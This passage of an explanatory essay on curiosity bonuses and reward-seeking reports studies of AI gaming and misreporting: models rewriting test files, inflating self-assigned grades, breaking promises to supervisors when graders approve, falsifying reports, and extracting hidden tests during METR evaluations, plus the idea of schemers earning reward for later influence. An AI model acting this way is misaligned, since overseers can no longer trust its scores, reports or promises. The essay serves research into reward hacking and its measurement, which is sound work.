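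Compression progress has the opposite fault here. Suppose the agent knows what kind of program produces the digits, and the secret number is 20 bits long. Finding the number after *n* black or white flashes shortens the record from *n* bits to 20, which gives a reward of *n* − 20. The reward grows the longer the agent watches before finding the number, although the discovery is the same. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that could decide when to look for the number would do best to wait for about 120 flashes.

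An agent could also earn the bonus again by relearning what its network had forgotten. VIME trained on its latest 100,000 transitions and in most tasks collected 5,000 between rounds of training. In those tasks, an agent that stayed away from a room for 20 rounds would have no stored experience of it. Its network might then forget what it had learned about the room, and the agent could return for a second bonus. It could keep doing this by alternating between two rooms, if the network forgot each one while the agent was in the other.

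LPM has some protection against this because its bonus can be negative. If the error model still predicts the low error the room used to have, the agent gets a negative bonus when it returns and the error is higher. This offsets the positive bonus it gets from relearning the room. But the error model trains on only about 100 recent errors, so it may have lost its earlier estimate for the room too. It could then predict a high error there, and the agent would get no negative bonus on its return.

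Because it uses an error model, LPM can also reward an agent for watching a television whose noise gradually becomes fainter. The errors shrink even though the agent has learned nothing. If the fainter noise halves the squared error between two updates, LPM gives a bonus of 0.69. The simpler design would compare an old and a new forward model on the same faint noise and give no bonus, because both would be equally wrong.

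Only one of these failures, the attraction to moving walls, comes from an experiment with a trained agent. The others follow from the formulas, and a learning program might never discover them. A researcher could easily test them by replacing the random photographs in Hou and colleagues' maze with patterns that the agent can learn, or with noise that fades, and counting how many places the agent still visits.

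### A bonus for the agent's own knowledge

Surprise and novelty compare an observation with a prediction or a memory. Bayesian surprise and learning progress instead describe a change in the agent's knowledge, which is much closer to what designers want from a curious agent. The coin and the snow therefore stop producing reward once the agent has nothing more to learn from them. But the program still has to estimate the change from a network's weights, a compact state or a record of errors, and Dreamer's bonus shows that a reasonable estimate can be wrong in the case it was meant to handle.

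Even a perfect estimate of how much the agent learned would reward learning rather than knowing. Suppose an agent could erase a fact worth one bit and relearn it every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return would be about 50, whereas an agent that kept the fact would be rewarded for that bit only once. A bonus that subtracted lost knowledge at the same rate would make the erasure pointless, but the program would need its own record of what the agent used to know, stored where the agent couldn't change it.

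## Whether trained agents pursue the reward or the goal behind it

An agent that earns a bonus for learning could earn it repeatedly if it were able to erase a fact and relearn it. Whether a trained agent would do this depends on what training has led it to pursue, which researchers disagree about. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes an agent's habits and need not become something the agent wants. Others think a capable agent trained on reward may well come to pursue the reward itself.

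### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner describes reward by its effect in training. When a reward arrives, the training program estimates which of the agent's computations led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so training strengthens its responses to them. The robot may later find out that the button changes its network, but this gives the robot no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a plan to get it pressed.

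One objection is that training selects agents with high reward, so it should produce agents that want high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets its reward only at a goal that is the only red object in the world, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it did not produce animals that aim to do so.

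Another objection relies on theorems showing that certain learning algorithms eventually learn the policy that earns the most reward. These theorems assume that the agent explores enough to find every source of reward. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A real agent may therefore never learn to seek a reward it hasn't found, just as people who have never taken cocaine don't cross the world to get it, however rewarding it would be.

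Turner also expects an agent to protect its early goals. A robot that cares about clean rooms and understands the button can predict that pressing it would replace this care with an interest in the button, which would leave the rooms dirty. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess machine, except that the robot got its goal from training instead of from a designer.

The essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning. Turner accepts that AIXI would pursue reward, and that some people seem to value reward for its own sake. In a 2025 note, he adds that he had overlooked how language models differ from his robot. Language models have already been trained on text about rewards when reinforcement learning begins, so it could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

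### Why reward could become the goal

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the case for the other side. Training can strengthen a way of thinking wherever it helps, so one that helps in many situations can be strengthened more often. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task and meets each kind 100 times. Training can strengthen a trick that works in only one kind at most 100 times, but it can strengthen the habit of asking what the grader will check 100,000 times. If the habit helps a little everywhere, it could come to guide most of what the model does.

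Reward is only one of several goals that would work this way. An agent might pursue the total reward of the episode, the return on its current action, or being selected for use after training. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, an agent that pursues the episode's reward and one that pursues the return on each action make the same choices, so training can't favour either. An agent with a mix of narrower motives could earn nearly as much reward. So could a schemer, an agent that earns reward now to gain influence for some later purpose. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that training will produce an agent that pursues reward or a closely related goal.

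Both sides agree on how the training algorithm works, but they disagree about which computations exist for training to strengthen and how well these carry over from one task to another. The answers may differ between a small network that starts from random weights and a language model already trained on thousands of discussions of AI.

### The two arguments in front of a television

The curious agents in the maze experiments are closer to Turner's robot. They started from random weights, and their policies received images but not the bonus as input. The bonus arrived while their networks were processing a changing picture, so training strengthened whatever made them turn towards the picture or press the button. A more capable agent might even come to want the pictures themselves, rather than the bonus or knowledge. Such an agent would ignore a source of random sounds, even if the sounds earned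 a larger bonus.

More varied training strengthens the opposite case. Suppose an agent trains in thousands of worlds, where the noise comes from a screen in one, a dripping tap in another and an opponent's dice in a third. No single object accompanies the bonus in all of them, but looking for whatever makes forecasts fail works in every world. An agent that had learned to do this would approach a new kind of noise without practice. Even this agent might not be pursuing the bonus itself. Researchers could test this by giving it a switch that raises the bonus without affecting its forecasts.

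The planning agent MAX, built by Shyam and colleagues, doesn't have to learn to pursue disagreement among its models, because its programmers wrote that aim into the planner. It seeks the disagreement that the planner calculates for imagined futures, so a switch that raised the number in a reward register would not attract it unless the planner's formula used that number.

### Exploiting, altering and wanting the reward

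People use "reward hacking" for several behaviours, some of which are stronger evidence about motive than others. Suppose a language model must write a program that sorts lists, and is rewarded if the program passes ten tests. The model exploits a flawed reward if its program recognises the ten test lists and returns stored answers. The tests work as designed, but they are a poor measure of sorting. The model alters the reward mechanism if it rewrites the test file so that every program passes. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, make the same distinction and call only the second behaviour wireheading.

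Wanting reward is a motive, and a model with that motive can do the task honestly, cheat, or do neither. It will sort honestly if that is the surest way to pass, while a model with no interest in reward may rewrite the test file because training strengthened that habit. Counting hacks therefore measures how often a model obtains counterfeit utility, not why it does so.

### From gridworlds to models that grade themselves

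*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early set of tests, separated the reward the agent received from a performance score it never saw. In one test, the agent has to water tomatoes. If it steps on a certain tile, all the tomatoes look watered, and it receives reward as if they were. The tile is a simple delusion box. Neither of the two learning programs tested solved the whole set of problems satisfactorily. This is unsurprising, since the hidden score never affected their training, and their failure doesn't show whether they were pursuing the reward or the goal behind it.

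*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. The agent pursued neither the reward nor the goal. Turner's argument about red objects predicts this kind of result.

Africa and Ting tested wireheading directly by letting language models grade themselves. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, on judging whether film reviews were positive, and on summarising news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the first condition, an external score determined the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

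The first result is a proof that an agent with the highest possible return will always give itself the top grade. If honest work earns at most 0.2 in a round, a grade of 1 earns at least 0.8 more. The discount factor makes no difference, because the agent can give itself the top grade in every later round whatever it does now.

When Llama set its own reward on summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external scoring. Accuracy here measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, not the share of summaries that were right. The average self-assigned grade for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it had no effect. Making the grade the reward accounts for the difference of about 0.37, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews,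 where the right answer is clearer, the excess was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right.

These models obtained counterfeit utility, but both sides of the dispute would have predicted that. The program asked for a grade in every round, so the models could hardly avoid discovering that high grades brought reward. Turner agrees that an agent that hits its reward button while exploring becomes more likely to hit it again, and he advises designers to keep the button out of reach until the agent understands what the button does. To test whether the trained model is pursuing reward, researchers could tell it that low grades now bring reward and look at the next grade it gives, before any further training.

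### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran a similar test. They measured reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. A model that satisfies the grader for some further purpose also counts as reward-seeking by this measure.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and transcripts of meetings. One copy read that the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The documents never described what AI models do, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then solved the same programming tasks. If *R* is the share of programs that use the compact form, the gap is

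*R*(grader wants compact, users want loops) − *R*(grader wants loops, users want compact).

A positive gap means the model favors the grader, and a negative gap means it favors the users. The documents have to describe a conflict between the two because a model might otherwise treat whatever the grader rewards as what users want.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the test, partly because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. A small gap in a single model is therefore weak evidence, and a change in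 the gap during training is better evidence because both measurements use the same documents.

Researchers applied the test to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training. This increase was clear on short tasks but uncertain on some others. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

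In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

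The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers usually compare log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to change. On that scale, the gap grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed the same pattern.

They also tested two models that had learned to rewrite the test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On short tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned test files, so these models had probably learned something broader than how to rewrite them. But the difference between 86 and 15 shows that two models can both alter the reward mechanism and still differ greatly in how much they respond to the grader's wishes.

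This is close to the test proposed earlier for curious agents, in which researchers correct an agent's forecast of its bonus without letting it practise. The late o3 model broke promises mainly when it believed the grader would approve, whereas a model with only a fixed habit of breaking them would have done so equally often in both copies. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce more than narrow habits.

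The result doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake. A model would behave the same way if it pleased its grader to protect some other goal, or if it had a general habit of doing what graders like. The result also comes from a single training run, and the millions of words of invented documents the model read may have changed more than its beliefs about graders.

### A rule against gaming tests

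Even if training can make a model follow its grader, a goal the model learned earlier might prevent this, as Turner expects of the robot that cares about clean rooms. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested a similar idea by first teaching the model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution, a list of rules for its conduct, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. They used documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which another model rewarded answers that followed the constitution. They then trained the model on programming tasks in which cheating earned reward.

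The tasks used to measure cheating had tests that contradict the instructions, so an honest program can't pass. In one set, the original gpt-oss-20b cheated on 3 per cent of tasks before this training and 38 per cent after. The models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward the constitution during the training did not reduce cheating.

The models with the constitution still cheated less than the original model on written tasks that reveal how the grader can be fooled, such as a thank-you note that the grader scores by counting words like "grateful". This supports Turner's view in part, because the models learned to cheat where cheating had been rewarded and kept more of their earlier training elsewhere. A strong general desire for reward should have affected the thank-you notes too. But the models did not keep following the rule in programming, perhaps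 because they had learned to follow it without caring about it.

### Cheating outside training

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts as cheating any attempt to do better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

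| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The curious agents present a similar problem, because their bonus could come from learning or from noise.

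These attempts exploited flaws in the tests, and METR did not train the model, so cheating could not bring it any training reward. The model may have carried over a habit from training, aimed for a high score, or believed the score would count towards its training. It may also have misjudged what the instructions allowed, since METR thinks their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR says it focused on the model's capabilities, not its alignment. To test motive, researchers could change what cheating achieves. For example, they could leave the hidden tests available but make them irrelevant to the score, and ensure the model knows this. If it still extracted them, a wish for a high score would be a poor explanation.

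A model's written reasoning offers more direct evidence. OpenAI reports that during capabilities training, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how their tasks were rewarded, graded or supervised. The increase appeared in games as well as in tests of capability and alignment. In one example, which Højmark and colleagues chose for its clarity, the user asks for an odd number, but a block of data shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model decides to satisfy the grader. In their tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of cases and took an action aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent.

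A model that writes about getting a high score may still mean only that it wants to do the task well, or may be repeating what people have written about AI. Evidence from inside the network avoids this problem. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to hack. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had helped it earn reward. But a model that cares about its task can also use information about the grader, just as the chess machine that wants to win uses its counter.

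### Bonuses for varied text

A language model also needs to explore. If it always answers a question in the same way, training can't discover a better answer. One remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over several possible next words. For each choice, the bonus is

−Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each option. Python treats single and double quotation marks as equivalent, so choosing between them doesn't affect what a program does. A model that picks one at random, with equal probabilities, has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. It would have the same entropy if it were choosing between two different methods of solving the problem.

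If the program sums this bonus over the whole answer with a weight of 0.01, 145 meaningless choices add slightly more than the one point for a correct answer. Averaging the bonus over the answer removes the incentive to write at length, but the choice of quotation mark still counts as much as the choice of method. The choice of quotation mark works like the coin pixel, except that the model's own sampling provides the randomness, so the model always has access to it.

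Other curiosity bonuses would have similar weaknesses. A prediction-error bonus would reward spelling mistakes if the model assigned them a low probability. A novelty bonus based on wording would reward paraphrases. One based on meaning would not, but it could reward answers that are unusual because they are wrong. An information-gain bonus should stop rewarding the choice of quotation mark once the model has learned that it doesn't affect the result.

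These weaknesses follow from the formulas, but a training program might never exploit them. Researchers could check by gradually raising the weight of the bonus and counting how many different correct methods and how many different wordings the model produces. If only the number of wordings rises, the bonus is rewarding meaningless variation.

### A better bonus and a better goal

Repairing a curiosity bonus changes which actions bring reward. Training then strengthens different computations, but it still selects for everything that accompanies the reward. Suppose an agent is trained with a bonus that measures learning perfectly, in mazes where every unexplored room is behind a door. Opening doors always leads to learning in these mazes, so the agent may become fond of opening doors. If it does, then in a new maze with a library in the corridor and a hundred empty cupboards, it would open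 the cupboards, even though the bonus still measures learning correctly.

An agent that pursues reward would treat a repaired bonus as new information about what is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues make this point about the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal. The remedy is to add training cases where the wrong goal and the right one require different actions. This works on an agent that has learned to seek doors, because going to a door would no longer always earn reward. But an agent that predicts what the grader wants will also do well on the new cases, so training on them won't correct its goal.

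The self-grading experiment has the same limit. When the grade no longer determined the reward, most of the grade inflation disappeared on the clearer tasks. This result fits a model that pursues reward, since inflated grades no longer brought any, but it also fits a model that aims to grade honestly. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades to influence other decisions, such as whether its developers release it.

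Repairing the bonus can still affect what an agent comes to value. If Turner is right that training strengthens the computations that lead to reward, a bonus that rewards noise strengthens an interest in noise, and one that rewards only learning makes an interest in knowledge more likely to develop. The agent's values also depend on its training environments and the concepts it already has.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward. A researcher could offer a curious agent a similar choice between two rooms. One would contain a switch that raises the bonus but teaches the agent nothing, and the other would contain a map of the unexplored maze but give no bonus while the agent read it. The agent would choose the switch if it wanted the bonus and the map if it wanted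 knowledge. The test would suit only agents that can plan, because they would have to know in advance what each room offers.

Redwood Research describes an "honest test" for language models, in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Doing so would be strong evidence that the model pursues reward, but a model that declined might either care about something else or not believe the offer.
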